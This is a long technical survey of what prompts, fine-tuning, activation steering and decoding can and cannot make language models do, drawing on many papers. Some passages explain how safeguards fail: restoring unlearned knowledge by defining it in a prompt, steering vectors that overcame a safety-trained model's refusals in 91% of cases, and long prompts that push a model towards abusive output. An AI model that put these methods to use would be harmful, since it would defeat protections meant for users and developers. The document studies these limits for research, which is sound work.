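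To test the theory, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on random coins. For the single coin with a bias of 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors made both networks predict optimally, but none of the 64 possible text prompts of six flips did. For the mixture of two coins, no prompt of length six was enough, and neither were soft prompts of length 25. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum in both networks, and a rank-4 LoRA update reached it in the transformer.

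The proof covers only text prompts. A soft prompt can put a network into states that no sequence of flips produces, so the soft prompt's failure on the mixture is only an experimental result about these two small networks. In an untrained transformer, a soft prompt came fairly close to the right predictions for the mixture, but its predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used for tuning.

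### When a prompt can produce a mixture

The single peak comes from the uniform spread of coins in pretraining. Suppose instead that 99.9% of the training coins were fair and 0.1% always landed tails. A prompt of ten tails is 1,024 times as probable with an always-tails coin as with a fair one, so it leaves the belief split almost evenly between the two kinds. Wolf's two-component model goes through a similar state as it shifts from polite to abusive text.

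*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* also constructs a collection of tasks in which the prompt acts as a program that computes the desired starting belief. For every computable mixture of coins, there is then a prompt that produces it. The paper calls this construction artificial, but a prompt in ordinary language can do something similar. A user can write that a coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and a model that has learned some statistics may use this information. The coin networks could not be given such a description, so their failure is stronger evidence about prompting with examples than about prompting with descriptions.

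Descriptions are also limited, because the model must have learned how to use them. This limit matters for the paper's other difficult case, the substantially new task. A coin with a bias that never came up in training isn't substantially new if training covered the whole range of biases. For large language models, it is hard to say what does count as new, according to the paper. Even an ideal predictor that mixes all computable processes might need very long prompts, and whether short ones would be enough is an open problem.

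### The claim that examples can replace fine-tuning

*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* is far more optimistic. It claims that for any fine-tuned model and any error $\varepsilon>0$, enough examples in the prompt bring the base model's output distribution to within $\varepsilon$ of the fine-tuned model's. The theorem assumes unlimited context and computing power, access to the fine-tuning data, and a base model that can simulate any Turing machine.

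The coins are a counterexample for a model without that last ability. Suppose we prompt the ideal coin predictor with 50 sequences of 50 flips, half of them from each of the two coins. About half of all the flips are heads, so the predictor assigns a high probability to all of them coming from one fair coin. After ten more heads, it gives another head a probability of 0.502 instead of the correct 0.8. Adding more sequences to the prompt increases the error, but fine-tuning on such sequences corrects it.

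The paper also estimates how many examples are enough. For predicting the next token in $m$ contexts, with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a failure probability of $\delta$, the number grows as

$$\frac{mV}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac m\delta.$$

To get this, the proof draws next tokens from the fine-tuned model in each context and counts them. With enough draws, the frequencies come close to the fine-tuned model's probabilities. The proof then assumes that the base model, with all the draws in its prompt, reproduces these frequencies up to an error $\eta$. It takes $\eta$ to be small without bounding it, which amounts to assuming that the model can learn the task from examples. The draws also come from the fine-tuned model, so someone must do the fine-tuning first.

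For a vocabulary of $V = 50{,}000$ tokens, 100 contexts, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the paper gives a figure of 4.6 billion examples. At one token each, they would fill 4,600 context windows of a million tokens. The paper's detailed derivation produces $V^2$ where the theorem has $V$, which would raise the figure to about 260 trillion. A standard, sharper argument does give a figure proportional to $V$, about 520 million examples.

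A second bound, for outputs of $l$ tokens and a prompt chosen separately for each context, is much smaller:

$$\frac{l\log V}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta.$$

For one token and the same values, this is about 5,000 examples, which would easily fit in a modern context window. But if the fine-tuned model spread its probability evenly over all 50,000 tokens, 5,000 draws would miss at least 45,000 of them. The proof limits the error on each possible output separately, while the theorem is about the sum of these errors.

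For a linear classifier with $d$ input dimensions, the paper's bounds are $d/\varepsilon$ examples, or $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ if each question gets its own nearby examples. The second bound is about 460 for the values above. Both again assume that the prompted model behaves like a classifier trained on the examples. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove that adapting parameters and adapting through context are exactly equivalent for a narrow class of models, those with fixed features, a linear output layer and squared error.

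### The same data in context and in the weights

Whether a language model learns more from data in its context or from fine-tuning depends on what it has to do with the data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and offered four names to choose from.

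With the whole dataset in its context, the model was almost always right. After plain fine-tuning on the same sentences, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It chose the wrong names because those had followed descriptions in the training data.

The gap was smaller on a dataset of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The model got some reversed facts right after fine-tuning alone, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, putting them in context barely helped either. When Lampinen and colleagues put documents from their largest datasets in context, they also had to leave out seven-eighths of them, because the model did worse as the context grew.

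They then put the training data in a model's context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the expanded set did about as well as learning in context, and often better. The weights could hold the knowledge in a usable form, but training on the original sentences alone hadn't stored it that way.

Fine-tuning does better when the aim is to learn a statistical pattern. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught artificial languages, whose strings follow fixed grammar rules, to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They scored each model on how reliably it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with one error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

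With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. For in-context learning, the researchers compared models using at most 32 strings, because more would not fit in every model's context window. Average in-context scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. When both methods used the same number of strings, most models still scored higher with fine-tuning, though Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B scored nearly as well in context.

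On languages with altered rules, the two methods did equally well, and both handled only the smallest alteration. Learning in context was more sensitive to the choice of symbols. Replacing a language's symbols with tokens that are rare in pretraining lowered its scores considerably, even though the grammar was the same.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the conflicting results of earlier comparisons largely to unequal conditions. Some studies used different model sizes or numbers of examples for the two methods. Others fine-tuned for only one pass through the data. Their comparison equalizes the data but not the amount of computation, and it leaves out models trained to follow instructions.

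*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) found a similar division of labor in newer models. Researchers updated the models' weights while the models read a document. For models with softmax attention, this lowered prediction loss by 5–20%, more than attending to the full text did. But the models retrieved nothing from the updated weights on eight benchmarks of long-context recall and knowledge. Writing facts into the weights by the same method stored the facts' format and damaged the models' reasoning. However, training a conclusion into a LoRA update as a way of behaving worked as well as putting it in context.

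*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proposes a test for choosing whether to put new data in the context or train them into the weights, which measures in bits what the data contribute in each place. The test stayed within its stated error rate on tables, airfoil pressure measurements and GPT-2, none of which is close to a current chatbot.

### What more examples and longer windows add

Context windows large enough for thousands of examples let prompts substitute for training sets. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues reported that accuracy often rises with the number of examples, especially on tasks whose answers have a fixed form. They also found, as *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes, that using the most examples did not always give the best results.

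*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point where the gains stop. On Banking77, a dataset of requests in 77 classes, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B leveled off at 50 to 70 examples per class, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in all. Shuffling the examples changed accuracy by 2–3%. A 70-billion-parameter model did better with few examples but got worse at the largest number. On graduate-level science questions with worked solutions as examples, it peaked at four examples. Extra examples helped only slightly in translation, which the model had presumably learned well in pretraining.

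Models can use examples of a familiar kind of task more easily than new knowledge. *CL-bench* (2026) consists of 1,899 tasks that require knowledge absent from pretraining but supplied in the context, such as an unfamiliar system of rules. The best model in its original evaluation, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The contexts average only about 10,400 tokens, so window size can't explain most of the failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve methods of handling the context on this benchmark and found that they did little better than including all of it.

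More recent models still learn less reliably from longer contexts. *LEAPS* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a range of open models on learning patterns from observations and tracking a changing state. Performance on both fell as the context grew. Open models often could not learn effectively from the observations, and post-trained models often did worse than their base models.

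A larger window can still help in long tasks. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks for up to 12 hours. It scored higher with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. In both setups it could also keep notes in files, which may be why a window five times as large did not help more.

### When context replaces knowledge in the weights

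Context can also take the place of learning during training itself, which has a cost. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, define $\mathcal I_k(\rho)$ as the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the average error at or below $\rho$ when the model sees $k$ tokens of context. For a longer context of $m$ tokens,

$$\mathcal I_m(\rho)\le\mathcal I_k(\rho).$$

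The inequality holds because a model with the longer context can ignore the extra tokens. It shows that weights that store less can be enough, but not that training will produce such weights.

Their experiments suggest that it does. They trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens from books, using context windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Results on short tests of language understanding and knowledge peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. When the researchers kept the long sequences but removed the long-range context, both the rise and the decline disappeared.

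They also fine-tuned Qwen3 models on questions from fields such as law and health, with eight documents before each question. When more of these documents came from the question's field, the models later did better with helpful documents but worse with misleading ones or none. A developer who trains a model with relevant documents in its context therefore makes it easier to steer with text, including false text.

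### Putting removed knowledge back

Developers sometimes try to make a model safer by removing dangerous knowledge from its weights, which is called unlearning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a user can put the knowledge back through the prompt. Perfect unlearning would not prevent this, even though it would leave the model as if it had never trained on the forbidden material.

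Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger but has to keep "cat", "big" and "striped", because the model needs them to answer permitted questions. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again.

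The user here supplies much less than someone who writes a whole program or stores a function in a soft prompt. One definition is enough because the weights still contain everything it refers to. How much a user would have to supply in a real case depends on how much related knowledge remains, and Shumailov and colleagues do not measure this. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

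Some unlearning methods impair a model's use of context. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) gives examples in which models answer questions about an author wrongly after standard unlearning. One model says the author grew up in Tokyo instead of Karachi, and another produces only repeated fragments. Versions trained to keep using information from the context give correct answers. The damage might hinder someone trying to restore forbidden knowledge, but it would hinder a user with a legitimate document just as much.

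Leaving material out of pretraining faces the same difficulty. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove dangerous content. The strongest filter removed more than 8% of the documents. The paper also released a version of the strongly filtered model with a further safeguard added after pretraining, and lists better resistance to attacks through the context as its advantage.

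## What is out of reach for text prompts of limited length?

Most long outputs are out of reach for shorter prompts because there are too few prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{50}$ prompts of up to ten tokens, but $10^{60}$ strings of twelve tokens. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one output, so these prompts can reach at most one in ten billion of the strings, whatever the model's weights or architecture.

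Sampling barely changes the count of reachable outputs, because at most two outputs can have a probability of one half or more after any one prompt. Yu and colleagues use a similar count for prompts that must be shorter than the answer by a fixed proportion. If prompts can be at most 90% as long as the answer, then for every model and question, some seven-token answer has a probability below one half after every allowed prompt.

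A longer prompt can quote the wanted output and ask the model to repeat it. The counting argument doesn't rule this out, because such a prompt is longer than the output. Nearly all the strings that short prompts miss are gibberish that nobody wants. A short prompt can still get the model to produce a long text it has memorized, such as a national anthem.

Quoting works only if the model is able and willing to copy and the user already knows the text. Someone who doesn't know a random password can't get it this way from a model that has never seen it.

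Quoting also requires a long prompt when the behavior is a mapping from questions to answers. Suppose the questions are all 16.8 million strings of 24 binary digits, and each needs a yes or a no. An arbitrary table of answers contains 16.8 million bits, but a prompt of a million tokens can specify only about 16.6 million. For any given model, prompts of that length therefore reach fewer than one in $2^{167{,}000}$ of the possible tables. A table that follows a simple rule, such as "yes if the number of ones is even", may need only a one-sentence prompt. The count rules out most tables that have no such pattern, but we can't tell from it which ones a particular model misses.

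### Two questions with almost the same answer

Some behaviors are out of reach even when the prompt is long enough to contain every answer. Yu and colleagues prove that for some lists of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to give every possible set of answers. In their setup, a single text prompt must work for the whole list and keep the average loss below a fixed limit.

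If answers have a maximum length, the builder can get around this by numbering all possible sets of answers and storing them in the weights, so that the prompt only has to contain the number. That number is about as long as all the answers put together. Without a maximum length, there are infinitely many sets of answers, and no fixed transformer can store them all.

The proof needs only two questions of equal length. Their answers share a long opening $y$ and differ only in the last token, A for the first question and B for the second. The prompt has to make the model write $y$ and then the right last token for each question.

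Prompts of up to $N$ tokens can't do this for every $y$. There are only finitely many such prompts, and each can make only finitely many pairs of answers likely, so there is some long opening $y$ for which none of them works.

Long prompts fail because attention is an average. When the model reaches the last token, the question is a few tokens between a long prompt and a long opening. If attention scores always lie between $-S$ and $S$, then $h$ question tokens among $n$ others get at most this share of the attention:

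$$\frac{he^{S}}{he^{S}+ne^{-S}}.$$

For a question of ten tokens, $S=2$ and 100,000 other tokens, the share is at most 0.5%. In every layer, it falls towards zero as the other text grows. The model's probabilities for the last token therefore become nearly the same for both questions. Since the probabilities of A and B can sum to at most one, the model can do little better than give each one half, for an average loss of about 0.69. The theorem puts the lower limit on this loss at about 0.60.

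Yu and colleagues state the theorem for prompts of polynomial length, but the proof doesn't use this restriction, so the result covers text prompts of any length. The theorem doesn't give a length at which a real model would start to fail. With $S=10$ instead of 2, the bound on the question's share falls to 1% only when the other text reaches about 480 billion tokens.

The transformer of Qiu and colleagues can run any program, including one that prints the right answer to each of the two questions. Yu and colleagues say there is no contradiction because that transformer was specially constructed. This can't be the whole explanation, since a theorem about all transformers would cover constructed ones too. The definitions also differ. Qiu's transformer uses hardmax attention, so a long text need not dilute the question's influence, and it writes out intermediate steps before the answer. Greedy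 decoding picks the right token even if it is only slightly more probable than any other, whereas a low loss requires the right token to have a high probability.

### Short prompts and long answers

Yu and colleagues also prove that a short prompt loses influence over a long answer. Let $|P|$ be the length of the prompt and $i$ the position in the question and answer that follow it. For any exponent $u$ below 1, the prompt changes the model's scores at that position by at most

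$$\frac{C\,|P|}{i^{u}},$$

where $C$ depends on $u$ and the transformer. Suppose prompts grow only as the square root of the answer's length. For long enough answers, adding the prompt then changes the average loss per token by as little as one likes.

A small change in average loss can accompany a large change in behavior. Suppose a model without instructions would begin an answer in French with a probability of one in 22,000, which is a loss of 10. The prompt "Answer in French" raises that probability almost to 1. After the first few words, the model would continue in French with or without the prompt, because the answer so far is in French. The prompt therefore determines the language of the whole answer, but over 10,000 tokens it lowers the average loss by only 0.001 per token.

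The theorem is more informative about answers that need guidance throughout. If a model can't do the later steps of a long proof, a brief instruction at the start won't help much with them.

### Long prompts and drowned questions

A prompt can also be too long. Yu and colleagues prove that if the prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, a given answer has almost the same loss after any two questions of the same length with the same last token. They call this the "Prompt Dominating Answer Phenomenon".

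For a question of $q$ tokens and an answer of $m$ tokens, the two losses differ by at most

$$\frac{2C}{|P|}\sum_{i=0}^{m}(q+i),$$

with another constant $C$ that depends on the transformer. If $C$ were 1, a prompt of a million tokens would limit the difference to 0.02 for a 50-token question and a 100-token answer. But the constant in the proof grows exponentially with the size of the attention scores and multiplies from layer to layer, so the bound may say nothing about prompts of any practical length.

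When there are $N$ such questions with $N$ different answers, the average loss is at least about $\ln N$. A model would get this loss by giving each answer equal probability regardless of the question.

It doesn't matter if the model loses track of the question when the behavior should be the same for every question. In the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, a long prompt makes the model abusive, and it can be abusive whatever the user asks. A long prompt might therefore make a model insult everyone but fail to make it answer a hundred different questions correctly. An attacker who cares about only one question can also avoid the problem by repeating that question in the prompt as often as necessary.

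In an experiment, Yu and colleagues gave four models 90 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The table lists how many problems each model solved on the first attempt:

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A request for a strict step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A condensed solution to the problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
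| Condensed solutions to all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The short request often moved the first error later in the answer but didn't raise the number of correct answers, which fits the theorem about short prompts. The condensed solutions were about a tenth as long as the full ones and stated the main idea, so their success shows more about the value of a good hint than about length.

With all 90 hints in the prompt, models sometimes followed the wrong one. For example, one model applied a counting method to a problem about logarithms. Still, models did far better with the long prompt than without it, and they picked the right hint too often to have lost track of the question.

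Yu and colleagues advise users to keep the prompt's length proportional to the answer's. To support this formally, they prove only that some specially built one-layer transformers avoid both problems at such lengths. Other experiments have found that thousands of examples in a prompt can improve accuracy, so drowning is not a general problem at the lengths people use.

### Information that never reaches the model

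A long prompt may also contain little information about what the user wants. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, consider a user who has one of $K$ equally likely tasks in mind. The user describes the task, the system may rewrite or filter the description, and the model acts on the resulting text. Let $B$ be the number of bits of information that this text carries about the task.

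The tasks have to be different enough that no single way of responding suits two of them. More precisely, for any two tasks, the KL divergences from the two ideal responses to the model's response must average at least $\delta$. The expected error is then at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{B+1}{\log_2K}\right)$$

whenever this is positive. The fraction comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of $K$ possibilities from $B$ bits.

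With 1,024 tasks, $\log_2K$ is 10, so some error is unavoidable if the prompt conveys fewer than 9 bits about the task. At 8 bits the error is at least $0.1\delta$, and at 5 bits it is at least $0.4\delta$. Better training can't remove this error, because the prompt doesn't fully identify the task. Even 9 bits doesn't guarantee success, since 512 equally likely messages carry 9 bits but each would have to stand for two tasks.

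The theorem doesn't show that text is too narrow a channel, since a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16.6 bits, more than enough to number 1,024 tasks. The bottleneck is more likely to be the user's description or the system's handling of it. Mguni and colleagues describe a patient who rates pain from 1 to 10. All severities within a tenth of the scale get the same rating, even if they call for different doses. But a patient who can type can also describe the pain more precisely, and the model can ask for details. The paper's conclusion that prompting can't make language models universal problem solvers depends on an assumed cap on $B$, which the paper doesn't measure for any real system.

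A second theorem in the paper covers systems that forbid some responses. Suppose a medical system is never allowed to give a probability above 60% that a patient needs urgent care. If the correct probability is 90%, no prompt can reduce the KL divergence below about 0.23, even though the system has complete information about what the user wants.

### Internal states that no text produces

Counting also shows that text prompts cannot reach most of a model's possible internal states. Only finitely many prompts fit into a context window, and even without a length limit, all prompts could be listed one after another. Each prompt produces one vector at a given layer and position. The possible vectors form a continuum, so prompts reach only scattered points in it.

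Suppose activation steering adds a random vector $v$ to a prompt's state $r$. The result matches the state $r'$ of some prompt only if $v = r'-r$. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so there are finitely many such differences, and the probability that a vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution equals one of them is zero.

Researchers compute steering vectors rather than drawing them at random, usually by taking the average state over prompts that show a behavior and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. If each group has only one prompt, and their states are $r_a$ and $r_b$, then $v=r_a-r_b$, and adding $v$ to $r_b$ gives exactly $r_a$, which is another prompt's state. For this reason, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* requires at least two prompts in each group.

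The proof then treats the model's initial weights as random. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered state of one and the ordinary state of the other is a function of the weights. With smooth activation functions, this function is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero. So finding one setting of the weights for which the two states differ is enough to show that they almost surely differ. Even if someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one position, the states almost surely differ at the next.

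This method comes from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025), which proves that the map from prompts to internal states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different states. The result still holds after any finite number of training steps, so the theorem about steering also applies to trained models. Both theorems assume arithmetic without rounding.

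*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains how a transformer can be injective even though many of its parts discard information. The model is invertible on real text, but two inputs may lead to the same output if they can be arbitrary vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that freely chosen input vectors can produce every possible output vector, so vectors fed in at every position may reach a state that no text produces.

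Because different prompts produce different internal states, an algorithm called SipIt can recover a prompt from its states. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until the state matches, then does the same at the second, and so on. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most two million trials, even though there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts.

The paper on steering ran SipIt on three chat models with up to about a billion parameters. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary states, but it found no match for even the first token from steered states, with any model or prompt. Taking the nearest token at each position instead mostly gave back the original prompt, which produced the ordinary behavior. The search covers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the claim that longer prompts can't reach the steered states either rests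 mainly on the theorem.

### Different states, same behavior

A caption in the same paper makes the stronger claim that no real prompt exhibits "steered model behavior". This doesn't follow if behavior means what the model writes. By the injectivity theorem, "Translate this, please" and "Please translate this" produce different internal states, yet the model may give the same translation. Adding a random vector of length $10^{-30}$ almost surely moves the model to a state that no prompt produces, but it would hardly ever change a word of the output.

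The theorem excludes only exact matches to a state. Like the attention bound of Bhargava and colleagues, it doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the tokens the state leads to. The paper leaves near matches to future work.

In the paper's own experiments, the researchers put examples of the steered behavior into the prompt and compared the resulting internal states with the steered ones. With enough examples, the model's behavior became more like the steered behavior, while its internal states moved further from the steered states. This is compatible with the single formula for examples and steering in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, because two different internal states can give the same probabilities.

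In another of the paper's tests, a simple text-based method overcame the refusals of several models almost as often as steering did. The text method never worked on one model with additional safety training, while steering overcame that model's refusals in 91% of cases. This is evidence of a gap between steering and text prompts for that model, but the test included only one text method.

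## What do truncated sampling and finite precision put out of reach?

In exact arithmetic, a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. But deployed systems often give most of the vocabulary a probability of zero, because decoders discard unlikely tokens and computers round very small numbers to zero. Rounding can also erase the difference between two long texts, so the model gives both the same next token.

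### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both set all other tokens to zero and scale up the rest to sum to one. Suppose a model has only five ways to continue "The soup was", first without a prompt and then after a page of complaints about the restaurant:

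| Token | No prompt | Top-k, $k=2$ | Nucleus, $p=0.8$ | After complaints | Top-k, $k=2$ | Nucleus, $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| hot | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.167 |
| cold | 0.15 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.222 |
| salty | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.455 | 0.278 |
| vile | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.545 | 0.333 |

Adding the complaints lets both rules produce "vile", which neither could before, and makes "good" impossible. Under truncation, a token is therefore reachable only if some context brings it into the kept set, and a probability above zero is not enough.

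Nucleus sampling always keeps a token with a probability above $1-p$, and top-k sampling always keeps one with a probability above $1/(k+1)$. A prompt can therefore guarantee that a token is kept by raising its probability to just over 10% when $p=0.9$, or just over 2% when $k=50$. For a longer output, the same prompt has to ensure that each token is kept at its step. Prompts that force an output under greedy decoding meet this condition, since both rules always keep the most probable token.

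Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how much ordinary human writing these rules exclude. They ran five open models over stories, news reports and Wikipedia articles and checked whether the rules would have kept each token the writer chose. Top-k sampling excluded about 18% of the tokens at $k=10$ and 8% at $k=50$, and nucleus sampling excluded 8% at $p=0.9$. At an 8% rate, only about one in 4,200 passages of 100 tokens would survive whole if the exclusions were independent. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions can depend on each other, so the true share may be quite different. They tested each passage only in its own context, and a prompt that quotes the passage first could bring back many of the excluded tokens.

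Developers truncate because models give implausible words too much probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a model's distribution as the true distribution with a little smoothing added. The model with 1% fixed noise from the earlier example has this form. Its target string begins with a token that has a probability of $10^{-7}$ in every context. Without truncation, the string is possible but unlikely under every prompt. Nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$ always cuts that first token, so no prompt can produce the string.

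*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition under which truncation removes every token that should have had zero probability. If the model never underestimates a token's log probability by more than $\delta$, a threshold of $1-e^{-\delta}$ is high enough. This condition is hard to meet at the thresholds people use. A threshold of 0.0003, for example, is guaranteed to work only if the model never puts a token's probability more than 0.03% below its true value. Any threshold can also remove legitimate tokens. In tests by Garcés Arias and colleagues, a threshold of 0.0003 cut about 4% of the tokens human writers had chosen.

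Truncation can also make new behavior possible, such as text that never ends. If a model gives the stop token a probability of 1% at every step, plain sampling ends the text after 100 tokens on average, but a truncation rule that always cuts the stop token makes the text endless. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that this can happen with recurrent models, an older design, even if the model always stops under plain sampling.

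### Do the mixture theorem's prompts survive truncation?

Wolf and colleagues expect their prompts to work under truncation because the model converges to the ill-behaved component $P_-$. This convergence does carry over to greedy choices. In the earlier worked example, the log odds on $P_-$ are 5 after five sentences. The model's greedy token then matches that of $P_-$ whenever the most likely token under $P_-$ leads every other token by more than $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, in probability.

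But the theorem only requires $P_-$ to have a bad average score, and its most probable output may still be harmless. Suppose that after every prompt, $P_-$ gives a polite one-word reply with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks one of 100 insults, each with probability 0.006. Polite replies score +1 and insults −1. Even if the model has converged completely to $P_-$, the result depends on the decoder:

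| Decoding | Chance of a polite reply | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Nucleus, $p=0.9$ | 0.44 | −0.12 |
| Top-k, $k=10$ | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 |

If a model could produce one common insult and 100 rare pleasantries, truncation would make its behavior worse by removing the pleasantries and keeping the insult. The argument by Wolf and colleagues is most convincing for a component that behaves badly almost all the time, because it has few harmless outputs that decoding could make more likely.

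Truncation may also hide how close a model is to the tipping point. After three sentences in the worked example, $P_-$ has a weight of 0.007, so plain sampling would give about seven bad replies in 1,000. Nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$ would give none if the words that open a bad reply rank below those that make up the top 90%. Two sentences later, $P_-$ has a weight of 0.993, and the same rule may cut the openings of the remaining good replies. A tester who uses truncated sampling could therefore see only polite replies until the model turns abusive.

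An operator can also block a token in every context by setting its score to minus infinity. This prevents outputs that need that token, but it does little against a behavior that the model can express in other words. If "vile" is blocked, its probability is redistributed among the remaining tokens, and the model can still write "disgusting" or spell "vile" with smaller tokens.

### Tokens that are never the greedy choice

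Some tokens can't be the greedy choice in any context because of the model's last step. There, the model multiplies its final vector $h$ by one output vector $w_v$ per token to get the scores $z_v=w_v^\top h$. Take four tokens with these output vectors:

$$w_A=(1,0),\quad w_B=(0,1),\quad w_C=(-1,-1),\quad w_D=(0.1,0.1).$$

The first three vectors are the corners of a triangle, and $w_D$ lies inside it. It is a weighted average of the corners, with weights of about 0.367, 0.367 and 0.267. The scores have the same relation for every $h$:

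$$z_D\approx0.367\,z_A+0.367\,z_B+0.267\,z_C.$$

A weighted average can't exceed the largest number being averaged, so D never has the highest score on its own. At best, it ties with the other three tokens, when $h$ is zero. D's highest probability for any $h$ is about 0.252, and even then A and B are more likely.

Since this holds for every $h$, no text prompt, soft prompt or activation steering can make D the only top-scoring token. Sampling can still produce D. With $h=(1,-0.5)$, the scores of A, B, C and D are 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.05, so top-k sampling with $k=2$ keeps D and gives it a probability of 28%.

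Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved the general rule for any number of dimensions. If a token's output vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them, some other token is always at least as probable. Testing small recurrent models, they counted 6,155 such tokens in one design with 50-dimensional vectors and 2,064 in the same design with 200-dimensional ones. These counts are rough, because the researchers used an approximate test tuned to flag at least 1,000 words in each model.

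Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that, for each token, either finds a vector $h$ that gives the token the highest score or proves that none exists within a generous range. The test also allows for a bias, which some models include by adding to each token's score its own fixed number. A bias can give an interior token the highest score. For example, adding 1 to D's score alone puts D first when $h$ is zero.

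Grivas and colleagues found tokens that greedy decoding can never choose in 13 of 143 translation models, but in none of the seven language models they tested, one of which was GPT-2. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or fragments of garbled text. One of the few recognizable tokens was "erecti", a fragment of rare medical words that the model could still spell with other tokens. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformers and found no such tokens.

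According to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), someone who can query a commercial model's output probabilities can identify the tokens that greedy decoding can never choose, even without seeing the weights. Larger vectors make such tokens less likely, although Demeter and colleagues expected larger vocabularies to offset this in part. These tokens are probably too rare to explain why Bhargava and colleagues failed to make Falcon-7b output 54% of uniformly drawn tokens.

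### When a probability rounds to zero

Computers store a number as a fraction and an exponent, each with a fixed number of bits, so every format has a smallest positive number. Software usually subtracts the top score from all scores before taking exponentials. The top token then gets 1, and a token whose score is $g$ lower gets $e^{-g}$. If $e^{-g}$ is less than half the smallest positive number, it rounds to zero. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists the bits in each format, from which the gaps follow:

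| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Smallest positive number | Score gap that rounds to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit float (fp16) | 5 | 10 | $6\times10^{-8}$ | 17.3 |
| 16-bit bfloat (bf16) | 8 | 7 | $9\times10^{-41}$ | 92.9 |
| 32-bit float (fp32) | 8 | 23 | $1.4\times10^{-45}$ | 104.0 |

Even in fp16, rounding removes only tokens with a probability below about 3 in 100 million. As with truncation, a token removed in one context may still be sampled in another.

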